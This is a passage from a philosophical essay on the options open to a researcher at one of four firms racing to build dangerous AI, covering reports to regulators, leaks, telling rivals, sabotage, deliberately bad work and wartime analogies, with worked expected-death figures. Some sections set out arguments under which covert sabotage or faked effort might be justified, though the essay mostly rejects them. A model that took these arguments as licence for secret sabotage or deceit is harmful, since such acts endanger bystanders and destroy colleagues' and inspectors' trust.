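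According to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), Sagar also wants leakers to give their names in standard cases, where the wrongdoing is only suspected, so that the public can examine their motives. He allows anonymity when a leak reveals gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Motives matter more when the leaked document contains an estimate than when it is a photograph of a prisoner. Someone with a grudge can leak a genuine photograph, but readers of an estimate need to know whether the leaker picked the most frightening one or works for a competitor.

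A leaker who gives her name may still try to avoid punishment. Aftergood thinks that Snowden met most of Sagar's conditions, but finds his flight from prosecution more troubling than his broken secrecy agreement. He cites a judge who said he had no problem with leakers if they stood up in court afterwards. But a leaker has less reason to submit to a jury's verdict when she can't tell the jury why she leaked. Thoelecke (2026), in *The Public Interest Defense*, points out that Snowden could not argue that his disclosures benefited the public, because motive is irrelevant under the Espionage Act.

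### Telling a regulator

The researcher should first give the report to a regulator, if one can act on it. An official can check her documents against the firm's, ask for others and keep dangerous technical details out of the newspapers.

In the United States, her legal protection in late 2026 depends heavily on where she works and what her job is. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars the developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the firm, even if the firm has broken no rule. But the Act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't cover leaks to the press. Federal statutes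 protect reports of particular offences, such as securities fraud. Senators introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI workers nationwide, but it does not appear to have become law. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 2019 European Union directive requires internal and external reporting channels, proper investigation and protection from retaliation. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on her report or the danger is imminent. But because it covers reports of breaches of EU law, it may not help someone whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal.

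If the law lets her take the report to an official, she does her employer little or no wrong, because a private contract shouldn't be able to stop her. She also risks less, so her silence is harder to excuse. But going straight to a newspaper becomes harder to justify, because she could have raised the alarm without breaking a confidence.

This assumes that the official can act. An attorney general might agree with the whole report and have no power to stop a lawful project, let alone three more in other countries. He could still pass the warning to legislators. If he does nothing, she has met Delmas's second condition and has a better case for going public.

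The record of official channels is mixed. Aftergood mentions an American panel that reviews decisions to classify documents. Between 1996 and 2012 it completely overturned 27% of the decisions it reviewed and partly overturned another 41%, so officials sometimes correct each other. But Delmas describes the case of Thomas Drake, who objected to surveillance at the National Security Agency before Snowden did. Drake complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and committees of Congress. Years later he gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors dropped those charges just before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Snowden had good reason to doubt that official channels would work for him.

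### Telling the public

A leak to the public can put pressure on all four firms at once, but the rivals will read it too. Suppose the researcher's leak has a 2% chance of leading to an agreement that stops every firm. Stopping all four saves 200,000 people in expectation, so this possibility saves an expected 0.02 × 200,000 = 4,000 lives. Suppose the leak also has a 3% chance of making her firm's rivals hurry, perhaps because it shows how far ahead her firm is, and that hurrying raises the danger from 20% to 25%. Those five percentage points mean 50,000 more expected deaths, so this possibility adds an expected 0.03 × 50,000 = 1,500 deaths.

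The leak therefore saves an expected 4,000 − 1,500 = 2,500 lives. Equivalently, it lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 19.75% for everyone at risk.

The total depends heavily on the 2%, the figure she is least able to check. The leak saves lives on average only if the chance of an agreement is above 0.75%. If the chance is really 0.5%, the leak causes a net 500 deaths on average, while she believes it saves 2,500 lives. As with joining a firm to do good, the people most willing to leak will often be those who overestimate their effect. The risk of a mistaken leak also grows when many insiders judge separately.

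Delmas's conditions look more attractive when we estimate their effects. If editing out the technical details halves the chance that rivals hurry, from 3% to 1.5%, it saves another 750 lives in expectation. Snowden gave his documents to journalists who edited them before publication, whereas WikiLeaks published much of Manning's material with less care. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2020) discuss the popular image of the press as a watchdog, which makes journalists look like the obvious people to tell. Journalists are useful to the researcher if they understand what would help a competitor and will leave it out, but telling a reporter who wants to publish the most alarming page may be worse than telling no reporter.

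On these figures, she also has a reason to try a regulator first. Suppose a confidential report to a regulator has a 1% chance of leading to an agreement and no chance of making rivals hurry, so that it saves 2,000 lives in expectation. That is fewer than the 2,500 from leaking at once, but if the regulator does nothing, which happens 99% of the time, she may still be able to leak. If she certainly can, the two steps together save 2,000 + 0.99 × 2,500 = 4,475 lives in expectation. The firm might find out and seize her documents, but going to the regulator first is still better if she has at least about a 20% chance of being able to leak afterwards.

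These sums leave out the chance that firms that fear leaks will stop asking their staff to write honest reports about danger. Delmas answers a similar worry about public trust in government by saying that people have no reason to trust institutions that don't deserve it. But the researcher's problem is that her colleagues could lose information they need to make the system safer. If frightened managers cut back safety testing, and this raised the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, it would cancel out the benefit of the leak.

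### Telling a rival

The physicist Theodore Hall joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos at 18. In late 1944 he began passing information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, then an American ally. He feared what the United States might do if it were the only country with the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American design, in August 1949. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the government never prosecuted him, and the public learned what he had done only in the 1990s.

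Hall doesn't fit the usual idea of a whistleblower. Delmas draws on the legal scholar Youngjae Lee, who argues that traitors and spies undermine the resources a state needs to protect itself. Delmas thinks a whistleblower instead challenges how the state uses those resources, by exposing its secrets to the public. Hall told a foreign government in secret, so Americans couldn't debate or reverse his decision. He also didn't try lawful means first, though other scientists on the project sent the government memos and petitions in 1945 about how it should use the bomb.

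This alone is not enough to condemn Hall. Those memos and petitions did not stop the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he could hardly have told the American public about the bomb without also telling Germany and Japan. If an American monopoly on the bomb really threatened millions of people outside the United States, the fact that American law forbade him to help them would not settle what he should have done. He had a serious moral argument, which depended on the prediction that two nuclear powers would be safer than one.

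Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't prove Hall right, as some people think it does. We have seen only one course of events, and it included several occasions when the two countries came close to nuclear war. Even if his leak made war less likely, it could have raised the expected number of deaths. Suppose that a monopoly would bring a 10% chance of a war that kills one million people, while two nuclear powers would bring a 4% chance of a war that kills five million. War is less likely with two nuclear powers, but the expected deaths are 200,000 instead of 100,000. Hall also armed Stalin's government, which had already killed or imprisoned millions of its own people. He later said that he had been too sure of himself and mistaken about the Soviet state, though he was not ashamed of what he had done.

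Hall's influence is hard to measure because another physicist, Klaus Fuchs, independently gave the Soviet Union much of the same information. Hall may mainly have confirmed it. If so, he is less responsible for what the Soviet Union did with the bomb, but he also took a terrible risk for less benefit than he hoped.

Hall's argument is about the danger of only one country having a weapon. The danger from the four firms comes from anyone building the technology at all, so the researcher would only make it worse by sending her firm's designs to a competitor. If the leak had a 30% chance of making the rivals hurry and no chance of producing an agreement, it would cause 0.30 × 50,000 = 15,000 expected deaths. She could use Hall's argument only if she feared that her firm would use the technology to dominate everyone else, and even then she would have to explain why she trusted the competitor more.

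She might have a better reason to give a rival something that makes its system safer. If she knew of a fault that all four systems shared, and telling the other firms how to fix it lowered the risk from 20% to 19.9%, she would save 1,000 lives in expectation. But she could first ask her own firm to release the fix, and if the firm refused, she could give the fix to a regulator to pass on to everyone. She should also check whether the fix would make the rivals' systems more powerful, because the rivals might then go faster and lose the added safety.

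## The case for sabotage, and why it is harder to make

A leaker gives other people information and lets them decide what to do about the project, whereas a saboteur damages the work herself, usually in secret, so nobody else gets to decide. Sabotage is also normally a crime. The best argument for it is that the saboteur is defending people whom the project wrongly endangers.

If a man is about to shoot your neighbour, you may break his gun. He would normally have a right that you leave his property alone, but he can't complain about the gun while he is using it to threaten someone. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, applies this reasoning to the sabotage of oil companies:

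1. A company that knowingly does serious, wrongful harm makes itself liable to effective and proportionate defensive harm.
2. The victims, or people acting for them, may inflict that harm unless something else makes it wrong.
3. Damage to the company's property can be both effective and proportionate.

Arridge concludes that there is sometimes a justification for sabotage, though other considerations can outweigh it. Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, makes a similar case and insists that only property may be a target. Companies nearly always endanger people through objects, so hurting anyone would be unnecessary as well as disproportionate.

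### Brennan on special immunity

The political philosopher Jason Brennan argues that we may do to officials whatever we may do to private people who are committing the same injustice. He calls this the moral parity thesis. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, he describes how police in Ohio stopped a driver, Richard Hubbard, for a minor traffic offence in 2017 and went on beating him after they had pinned him down. Brennan thinks a witness could rightly have used force against the officers, just as against any other attackers. Many people who would defend a stranger against a mugger think it is different if the attacker is a police officer. Brennan says his thesis also vindicates government agents who "sabotage unjust efforts from within".

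One objection is that a democratic government has authority and a mugger doesn't. In *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense*, published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan answers by comparing the situation to a boxing match. Each boxer may punch the other, but neither has to stand still and be punched. Similarly, a government could be permitted to do something without anyone having a duty to let it. Even if we have a duty to pay its taxes, we might have no duty to let it commit a grave injustice. Brennan also rejects Estlund's judgement about the jailer and thinks Jason may let the innocent man escape.

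Sepe, reviewing Brennan's *When All Else Fails*, replies that an officer who uses force usually knows more than a passer-by. If one witness attacks the officer and another, who thinks the officer is in the right, attacks the first witness, the result could be worse than the original injustice. These are good reasons to be more careful about resisting officials, but they don't protect the four firms, because hardly anyone thinks company executives have special immunity. The researcher needs Brennan's thesis only if she works for a government or her firm is carrying out a government's orders.

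His theory has a limit that matters more to her. He defends acts that stop an immediate injustice, but a race between four firms is a systematic problem, and he says that violence is "rarely a good way to fix" one. He is similarly cautious about using deceit to change laws or governments.

### Delmas on uncivil disobedience

Delmas, who set conditions for leaking government secrets, defends many other kinds of lawbreaking in a later book. Civil disobedience is open and nonviolent, and those who practise it usually accept the punishment. According to Northeastern University's summary of the book, *A Duty to Resist*, Delmas thinks covert, evasive, violent or offensive lawbreaking can also be justified, and sometimes required. Sabotage is one of her examples of this *uncivil* disobedience.

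Delmas starts from the reasons philosophers usually give for obeying the law. NU Political Review's *All About Incivility* (2019) lists them as the duty to support justice, fairness to others, and the Samaritan duty, a duty to rescue people in peril when we can do so with little risk or hardship. Delmas argues that if we should obey the law because it protects people, we can have the same reason to break it when it leaves them in danger.

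One advantage of the Samaritan duty for the researcher is that it might still apply if the executives turned out to be blameless. Arridge points out that defence of others requires a wrongful threat, while the Samaritan duty applies whenever someone is in peril. But it is a duty to rescue people, so it gives her no reason to damage anything if nobody will be safer. A critical review of *A Duty to Resist* in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books says Delmas never makes clear how the familiar arguments for obeying the law support a duty to resist. Even a clear duty to rescue one group wouldn't settle what a saboteur may do to other people along the way. Delmas accepts that acting on principle is not enough to justify breaking the law.

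### Liability, proportionality and necessity

Harming some people to defend others is normally justified only if those harmed are liable to be harmed, and if the harm is proportionate, necessary and reasonably likely to work as a defence.

Arridge thinks a company can be liable because its board makes decisions that belong to the company and not just to the directors. Each of the four firms knows about the 20% risk, but could say it has no real choice because the others will carry on whatever it does. Arridge considers a similar excuse for oil companies, that the economic system limits their options, and replies that the biggest companies helped to create that system by lobbying. This is a good answer to a firm that lobbied against a law to stop all four, but a much weaker one to a firm that campaigned for such a law.

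An executive might also sincerely believe that the risk is only 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains why philosophers would disagree about whether he is liable. On one account, only people who are to blame for a threat are liable, so he is not liable if his belief was reasonable. On McMahan's account, a person can be liable for a threat he is responsible for, even if he is not to blame. If the executive isn't liable, the researcher needs a lesser-evil justification, which requires her to prevent much more harm than she causes. Financial damage that really removed a danger to a million people could probably meet this standard.

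The same comparison makes proportionality easy to satisfy for damage to the firm's property, but harder for harm to bystanders. Arridge imagines that you could stop a man from breaking your arm by breaking his little finger, but that doing so would also cause enormous harm to someone nearby. The attacker is still liable to the broken finger, but you may not break it. Similarly, an accident caused by sabotage could kill a cleaner or a visitor who had endangered no one.

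Philosophers disagree about how strict the necessity requirement is. Suppose you could stop an attacker by hitting him or by tickling him with a feather. The feather would do less harm, but you can't know that he is ticklish. Arridge thinks you may hit him, and that a defence need only be effective given what the defender can know. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, argues that a victim should sometimes choose the more harmful defence, such as breaking the attacker's arm if the milder option would injure a bystander. So the researcher needn't prefer a leak to sabotage just because the leak would cost her firm less money.

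Manson is stricter than Arridge and treats sabotage in a democracy as a last resort, after legal means and civil disobedience, unless the danger is too imminent to try those first. Someone who can still go to a regulator fails even Arridge's test. On the earlier figures, a confidential report saves 2,000 lives in expectation, so they would need some reason to think that sabotage could save more.

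### A defence that protects nobody

Manson writes that "futile defense is no defense at all." In the four-firm example, sabotaging one firm is futile even if it goes perfectly, because the risk stays at 20%. This also makes it harder for the researcher to argue that her firm is liable to sabotage, because Arridge thinks an aggressor is liable only to *effective* defensive harm. On that view, she would wrong the firm by damaging its property without reducing the risk, even if the firm is doing something terrible.

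Sabotage also has risks. Suppose it has a 5% chance of causing an accident that kills ten people. Suppose too that the four firms are about to sign an agreement to stop, and the sabotage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrecking it. Each firm might suspect its rivals of the attack, or refuse to admit the inspectors the agreement depends on.

| Effect of the sabotage | Calculation | Expected lives |
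|---|---|---|
| It delays one firm | 0 × 1,000,000 | 0 saved |
| It may cause an accident | 0.05 × 10 | 0.5 lost |
| It may wreck the agreement | 0.001 × 200,000 | 200 lost |

She is much more likely to cause an accident than to wreck the agreement, but the risk to the agreement accounts for nearly all of the expected harm. Even if she ruled out an accident, the sabotage would still cause 200 expected deaths. If no agreement were in prospect, it would cause only 0.5 expected deaths, but it would still save nobody.

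Arridge doubts that sabotage usually provokes a backlash, and cites an argument that campaigns for women's rights and civil rights, and against apartheid, relied partly on attacks on property, or the threat of them, to make peaceful campaigners look moderate. If sabotage were as likely to bring about the agreement as to wreck it, the 200 lives would cancel out. But those campaigns made public demands that a frightened government could meet, whereas an unexplained failure in a laboratory comes with no demand. If investigators trace the failure to a worried employee, the firms also have a new reason to distrust others who are worried.

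Brennan has a different reply to worries about a backlash. If a bully threatens to beat up two other children unless you give him your lunch money, Brennan suggests, you still have the right to defend yourself. That may be true when you are protecting yourself, but the researcher claims to be protecting a million people. She can hardly justify the sabotage on their behalf if it makes them less safe, even if someone else is to blame for the backlash.

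Some philosophers also doubt that defence must have a chance of success to be justified. Daniel Statman argues that a victim who can't save herself may still fight back to defend her honour. This is more convincing when the victim acts for herself and the harm falls on her attacker. It doesn't justify someone else putting bystanders at risk for a symbolic act.

Manson's answer to the problem of futility is that one act can be part of a larger strategy. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya claimed responsibility in 2017 for damaging an oil pipeline in the United States. One campaign group estimated that they delayed it by about two months, roughly as long as a protest campaign by thousands of people did. They received prison sentences of eight and six years. Manson thinks such acts might be justified as a necessary part of a promising long-term plan to limit climate change. This is plausible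 for emissions, because each barrel of oil left in the ground may do a little good.

In the four-firm example, closing only three of the firms does no good. If saboteurs at each firm independently had a one-in-ten chance of closing it permanently, the chance of closing all four would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That would save 20 lives in expectation, but a single act of sabotage would lose ten times as many in expectation by endangering the agreement.

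### Which facts would have to change

Several changes to the example would make sabotage save lives on average.

- **The other three firms have closed for good.** Stopping the last one saves 200,000 people in expectation, so even a 1% chance of success is worth 2,000 lives. Necessity then becomes the difficult condition. With only one firm left, governments may be able to close it lawfully, and the other three firms would have every reason to help.
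- **Fewer firms means less danger.** If closing one firm lowered the risk to 19%, and so saved 10,000 people, sabotage with the same side effects would need just over a 2% chance of closing it permanently.
- **A delay gives people time to agree.** Her firm might be so far ahead that the others make progress mainly by copying it. Slowing it down could then slow all four. This would have to raise the chance of an agreement by slightly more than one in a thousand to outweigh the side effects.
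- **Her firm is about to do something dangerous that the others are not.** If a test tomorrow would probably kill a thousand people in a nearby town, stopping it would save more than 500 of them in expectation, even though the race would continue.

The last case is closest to the emergencies Brennan has in mind. He praises Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who threatened to shoot fellow soldiers to stop them killing civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Thompson had people in front of him to protect, even though he did not end the war. He also acted openly, and the researcher might be able to do the same by raising the alarm or refusing to let the test begin.

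### Acting in secret

Even useful sabotage can be criticized for being secret. Manson takes from the philosopher John Rawls the view that people who break the law for moral reasons should do it publicly, to appeal to their fellow citizens' sense of justice. Defenders of uncivil disobedience reply that some good acts can't be done in public. *A Duty to Resist*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of people who helped runaway slaves reach Canada. They could not reasonably have been expected to reveal where the fugitives were hiding.

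This shows that secrecy is sometimes right, as when it keeps a fugitive out of danger. But hiding a fault in a dangerous technology can put people in danger, because colleagues who don't know about it may rely on the damaged part, or misread a test and decide that the system is safe. If a disaster would kill a million people, a hidden fault that raised its chance by a tenth of a percentage point would cause 1,000 deaths in expectation.

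A saboteur can answer part of the objection by owning up afterwards, as Reznicek and Montoya did. This lets a court and the public judge what she did, and it clears any colleague under suspicion. But it doesn't give anyone a chance to point out a mistake before she acts.

Manson also considers the objection that saboteurs force their private moral views on everyone else, and replies that basic human rights are not a private view and that no majority may vote them away. I'm not convinced this reply would be enough in the researcher's case, because her opponents may agree with her about the right to life but disagree about whether the risk is 20% or 1%.

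### Deceiving colleagues

Deceit is a separate problem from secrecy, because a person can keep a secret without lying. But a saboteur who stays in her job usually has to pretend every day that she is trying to make the project succeed.

The researcher's promise to the firm can't bind her to do something gravely wrong, as Renzo's irrigation example showed. That releases her from the work, but it doesn't permit her to pretend to do it. To justify deceit, Brennan relies on cases such as lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is. In that case lying is the only way to save someone, whereas the researcher can usually refuse and leave.

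Sepe worries that if voters know politicians consider lying justified whenever they think it will prevent an injustice, voters will have no reason to believe anything politicians say. The same could happen at the four firms. An agreement to stop would need inspectors, who would have to ask researchers what their firms were doing. If safety researchers had a reputation for lying in a good cause, nobody could rely on their answers or on their test results.

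In a defence of his theory published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan replies that it permits defensive acts when the conditions *really* hold, not whenever someone thinks they do. So the theory doesn't permit most of the lies Sepe fears. But an inspector can't tell which researchers have judged the conditions correctly, and a rare justified lie can damage her trust as much as an unjustified one.

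### Deliberately bad work

A mild form of sabotage is to stay in the job and do it badly. A forum post called *OpenAI employees* urged the company's staff to do this in response to its deal with the American military. Other people were saying that employees had a duty to resign, but the post argued that their only duty was to stop doing good work.

Several readers thought this was the wrong way round. One complained that the post treated quitting as a bigger sacrifice than giving up one's honour. This critic argued that an employee who disagrees with the company can leave and earn a good living elsewhere, but if she stays, she lets her colleagues believe she is on their side. Another reader replied that employees agree to do certain work for pay, not to do whatever would help the company most. A third argued that OpenAI's leaders had already broken their side of the bargain by abandoning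 its original mission. The first critic accepted that this could matter, but said anyone recommending underhanded behaviour should make that case in detail.

Withholding extra effort is different from faking effort. In a work-to-rule, employees do only what their contracts require. A researcher can stop working at weekends and tell her manager why without deceiving anyone, but if she pretends not to notice a fault that it is her job to report, she deceives everyone who relies on her.

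The best argument for a researcher doing her job badly rather than resigning is that she keeps someone more enthusiastic out of the post. The same argument favoured George taking the job in the weapons laboratory. In the four-firm example, it has the same weakness as the case for other kinds of sabotage, because the 20% risk would not fall even if all 500 of her firm's researchers did nothing for a year.

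Readers of the post disagreed about whether real companies are like this. One said that some employees would stop working properly and others wouldn't, which would make the system less safe without slowing its development. Another argued that hampering OpenAI would just help rivals who might be less careful. A third replied that if the leading laboratories all work less well, the whole race takes longer. That could be true if the leaders are far ahead, but it is a reason to slow down work that makes the systems more powerful, not to do safety testing badly, which would make the product more dangerous even if it arrived later.

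One commenter said he could conceivably take a job intending to do it badly, but would not turn against an employer he had joined in good faith unless the fate of the world was at stake and he was much more confident. The researcher would say her case is close to that exception. But when bad work and resignation both leave the risk unchanged, honesty is a good enough reason to prefer resignation.

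### The German physicists

People sometimes claim that German physicists deliberately held back their country's atomic bomb during the Second World War. The journalist Robert Jungk popularised this idea in the 1950s, and Thomas Powers later argued that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, had undermined it from inside.

Many historians doubt that German physicists deliberately held back work on an atomic bomb. In 1945 British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they learned about Hiroshima. One of them, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, suggested that they had failed because they didn't want to succeed. Otto Hahn said he didn't believe that. The German army had decided by 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, so the physicists never had anything like the money and staff of the American project.

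If the story were true, the physicists would have had a much better case than the researcher at the four firms. The danger was that Hitler in particular would have the bomb, so slowing the German project reduced that danger even though the Americans carried on. The physicists also had no honest regulator or free newspaper to approach, and open refusal could have been dangerous. But because secret sabotage looks so much like ordinary failure, we may never know how hard they tried to build the bomb. After the war, even a physicist who had simply failed had good reason to say or believe that he had held back.

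## How far are employees like soldiers?

The German physicists were civilians working on a weapon, which puts them somewhere between a soldier and the researcher at the four firms. Some arguments about soldiers apply to employees better than others do.

### Killing people and adding to a risk

An infantryman who shoots a defender kills a particular person, who would probably have lived had the infantryman not fired. The researcher kills nobody on a normal working day, and the danger she adds to will probably never harm anyone.

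This difference strengthens the case for staying to do good from inside. We routinely let people impose small risks on strangers, for example by driving, and a safety researcher may even make everyone safer. A soldier can hardly justify shooting at someone on either of these grounds.

But the difference doesn't help someone who only adds to the danger. In an online argument about Anthropic, a critic said that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. A defender of plans like Anthropic's thought a better comparison was a surgeon performing a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic replied that a surgeon needs consent.

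Surgeons operate on unconscious patients when surgery is their best chance, so a lack of consent doesn't always make an act wrong. A researcher whose work lowers the danger can use the same defense, but a colleague who only makes the system more powerful can't. That colleague is more like the extra murderer who points out that Bob was already in danger.

### Prison and a lost salary

A soldier who refuses to fight may go to prison or worse. In *Individual Liability in War*, McMahan (2012) considers an officer who threatens to kill a soldier for disobeying an unjust order. He assumes that the soldier may refuse even if the wrong the order requires is fairly trivial, and argues that the soldier may kill the officer in self-defence if the officer tries to carry out the threat. If the soldier obeys instead, the threat gives him a strong excuse.

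An employee who resigns loses her salary, and perhaps shares or a visa. These losses can be serious, but they are a much weaker excuse for taking part than a threat of death. The case for refusing is therefore stronger for an employee than for a soldier under such a threat, while the case for sabotage is weaker, because someone who can safely walk out has less reason to deceive her colleagues.

An unsure employee can also refuse more readily than an unsure soldier because a mistaken refusal is less likely to wrong anyone. Suppose a soldier disobeys a *just* order to protect innocent people, and they die. McMahan thinks this may be morally similar to killing them, because the soldier has a professional duty to protect them and they are his fellow citizens. Most researchers have no such duty to the people who would use their firm's product. A researcher who resigns from a project that turns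 out to be safe has usually wronged nobody, though some people may have to wait longer for a useful product. A safety tester whose colleagues rely on her to catch faults is a partial exception.

### Rivals who run the same danger

An army usually has an enemy who wants something it can get only by winning. In the four-firm example, the executives and their families may be among the million people at risk, whichever firm causes the disaster. The firms therefore share an interest in stopping, which opposing armies seldom do, and none needs to defeat the others first.

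This makes pressing for an agreement more attractive, and sometimes disclosing information too. A general who revealed his army's weaknesses to the enemy would normally endanger his soldiers, whereas a firm can gain from warning its rivals about a fault they share.

### The race as a defensive war

The comparison with war is closer if a firm says it is building the technology to stop a reckless competitor from winning. The firm may admit that the race is dangerous but claim to be defending people, as a country might reluctantly fight an invader.

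This defence fails in the original example because the risk is 20% whichever firm is ahead. Suppose instead that the risk depends on which firm finishes first, and that all firms still in the race are equally likely to win. With four firms racing, the average risk is still 20%, or 200,000 expected deaths.

| Firm | Risk if it wins | Overall risk if it alone drops out | Effect of dropping out on expected deaths |
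|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 22% | 20,000 more |
| B | 17% | 21% | 10,000 more |
| C | 23% | 19% | 10,000 fewer |
| D | 26% | 18% | 20,000 fewer |

Firms A, B and C can all truthfully say that a worse firm might win. But C makes people less safe by racing, because it is more dangerous than its average competitor. So a firm can't justify racing just by pointing to a worse one. D has no worse competitor, but its executives may sincerely believe it does, because they know their own precautions better than other firms'. Three of the four firms would be wrong if they all thought they were A.

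A researcher who has no idea which of the four she works for can't use this argument to justify helping her firm compete. The four effects add up to zero, so keeping her firm in the race would save no lives on average. She needs evidence that her firm is safer than the others, and her managers' confidence is poor evidence, because the managers at D are confident too.

Even A's defence differs from a country's. A defending army aims at the invaders, while A endangers the same million people it wants to protect. A has a one-in-four chance of winning, and if it wins, there is a 14% chance of disaster, so A itself would cause 35,000 expected deaths. But it would prevent 55,000 by reducing the others' chances of winning. Since everyone at risk faces the same danger, each of them is better off on balance. That is a serious argument for A to carry on if the others do. It isn't a reason to reject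 an agreement under which all four stop, because that would prevent all 200,000 expected deaths. If A lobbies against such an agreement, people can reasonably doubt that it is racing to protect them.

The defender of plans like Anthropic's also said he opposes unilateral nuclear disarmament, even though having nuclear weapons risks a catastrophe. But a country's weapons may protect it by deterring attack, and a firm's powerful system doesn't protect it in that way from a rival's system going wrong. The comparison is better if the main danger is the one Hall feared, that one side will dominate everyone else.

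### Workers who supply a war

Most employees' work is more like making shells than firing them. In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, Cécile Fabre (2009) considers workers who supply an army with weapons and transport, and those who supply its food, shelter, clothing and medical care. She thinks a worker's liability to attack depends on how far he is causally and morally responsible for the threat, whatever he supplies. She rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that people who make weapons for an unjust war can be liable to attack while people who feed or treat the soldiers can't.

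She also thinks a worker is liable only if his own contribution is significant enough. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) quotes her examples. Tightening screws on tank engines or designing a tiny part of a gun doesn't reach the threshold. Negotiating a factory's contracts with the army might, as might driving a truckload of munitions or protective clothing to the troops.

Helen Frowe is less forgiving of civilians. In *Understanding Defensive Killing*, an interview with Marshall, she says that civilians can forfeit their rights against attack by responsibly contributing to an unjust war, for example by making munitions, passing on intelligence or providing medical supplies. Cawston, reviewing the 2014 collection *How We Fight*, reports that Frowe rejects three common defences of civilians: that soldiers' own choices come between the civilian and the victims, that a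 civilian's contribution is too small, and that civilians don't know their side is posing an unjust threat.

Frowe thinks it is rarely permissible in practice for soldiers to attack such civilians. It is hard to kill a munitions worker without also killing innocent people nearby, and killing one worker usually achieves very little.

Beebee and Kaiserman summarise a difficulty that Lazar raises for both Fabre and Frowe. If it takes a lot of responsibility to make someone liable to be killed, many soldiers on the unjust side won't be liable, but if it takes only a little, many civilians will be. This is a serious problem for an army deciding whom to shoot, but it matters less to a researcher deciding whether to resign. Fabre's threshold is about what others may do to a worker, so the researcher can't cite it to show that her own work is permissible.

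### Contribution, distance and knowledge

Beebee and Kaiserman complain that philosophers call contributions large or small without saying how to measure them. They propose a measure. Take all the causes that were together enough to produce an effect, with none to spare. For each one, ask how likely the effect was given that cause and the background circumstances. Then divide by the total for all of them:

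contribution of cause *i* = P(effect | cause *i*) ÷ [P(effect | cause 1) + … + P(effect | cause *n*)]

Suppose a drunk driver crashes in the rain. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given his drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 82%, and the rain about 18%.

How much someone contributes depends on the circumstances as well as the job. If anyone could have tightened a screw, and inspectors would have caught a loose one, the man who tightened it contributed very little. If only one specialist could do it, and he noticed by luck that the screw was loose, he may have contributed a great deal. A truck driver contributes less if other drivers are waiting to take over. So a researcher can't tell from her job title how much she contributes, and she may never find out whether a colleague would have had the same idea a week later.

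It is unclear how much this measure matters morally. Beebee and Kaiserman don't claim that people who contribute more are liable to more harm, and Tadros denies it. According to Justice Everywhere's *Introduction* to a symposium, Carolina Sartorio doubts that one thing can be "more of a cause" than another in any way that affects responsibility. If she is right, "I only did a little" is a much weaker defence than it sounds. Another symposium contributor argues in Justice Everywhere's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that if only people who causally contribute are liable, many soldiers will escape liability too. Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, thinks that some people who profit from an unjust war can be liable without contributing to it at all. This is relevant to employees who hold shares.

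An employee also has a poor defence if she says that any disaster is years away from her work. Beebee and Kaiserman give two examples that show why. In one, a man lights a very slow fuse, and the bomb kills someone days later. In the other, the fuse goes out almost at once, but seconds later lightning strikes the bomb and sets it off, killing someone. The man contributed more to the death in the first case, although it took much longer.

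Other people's choices seem to matter more than the delay. Most people think a cutler isn't liable to be killed because a stranger uses one of his knives to threaten someone. But we would judge the cutler very differently if the customer had told him before paying that he planned to murder someone, even though the knife and the cutler's distance from the victim would be the same.

### The Zyklon B trial

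In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his deputy, and Joachim Drosihn was its senior gassing technician. The firm was the sole agent for the gas east of the Elbe. Its ordinary business was killing lice and other vermin, but the SS also used the gas to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. According to the prosecution, the camp was receiving nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

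*The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of the trial, shows how much depended on what the defendants knew. Tesch's lawyer argued that it was no war crime to supply a product with legitimate uses. The prosecution replied that the men knew the gas was also used to kill people. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's account of a meeting with army leaders. According to Sehm, Tesch had suggested killing Jews with gas in the way his firm killed vermin and had offered to train the SS. Sehm made a note of what he had read, then burned the note the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer said that Tesch had told her about the gassing and seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it.

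There was no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew. But he ran the firm while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year, and took a commission on its profits. The Judge Advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the case against Weinbacher rested on how the firm worked. The court could ask whether a man in his position would have failed to notice the deliveries to Auschwitz.

Drosihn checked delousing chambers and had visited several camps, where he had seen things he called contrary to human dignity. He said he had never been to Auschwitz and denied knowing about the gassing. The Judge Advocate asked whether any evidence showed that he could influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, he was not guilty, whatever he knew.

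The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and acquitted Drosihn. Tesch's lawyer argued in his plea that the SS would have found another way, and Weinbacher's lawyer argued that the SS would have handed him to the Gestapo if he had refused. The court still sentenced both men to death, and they were hanged.

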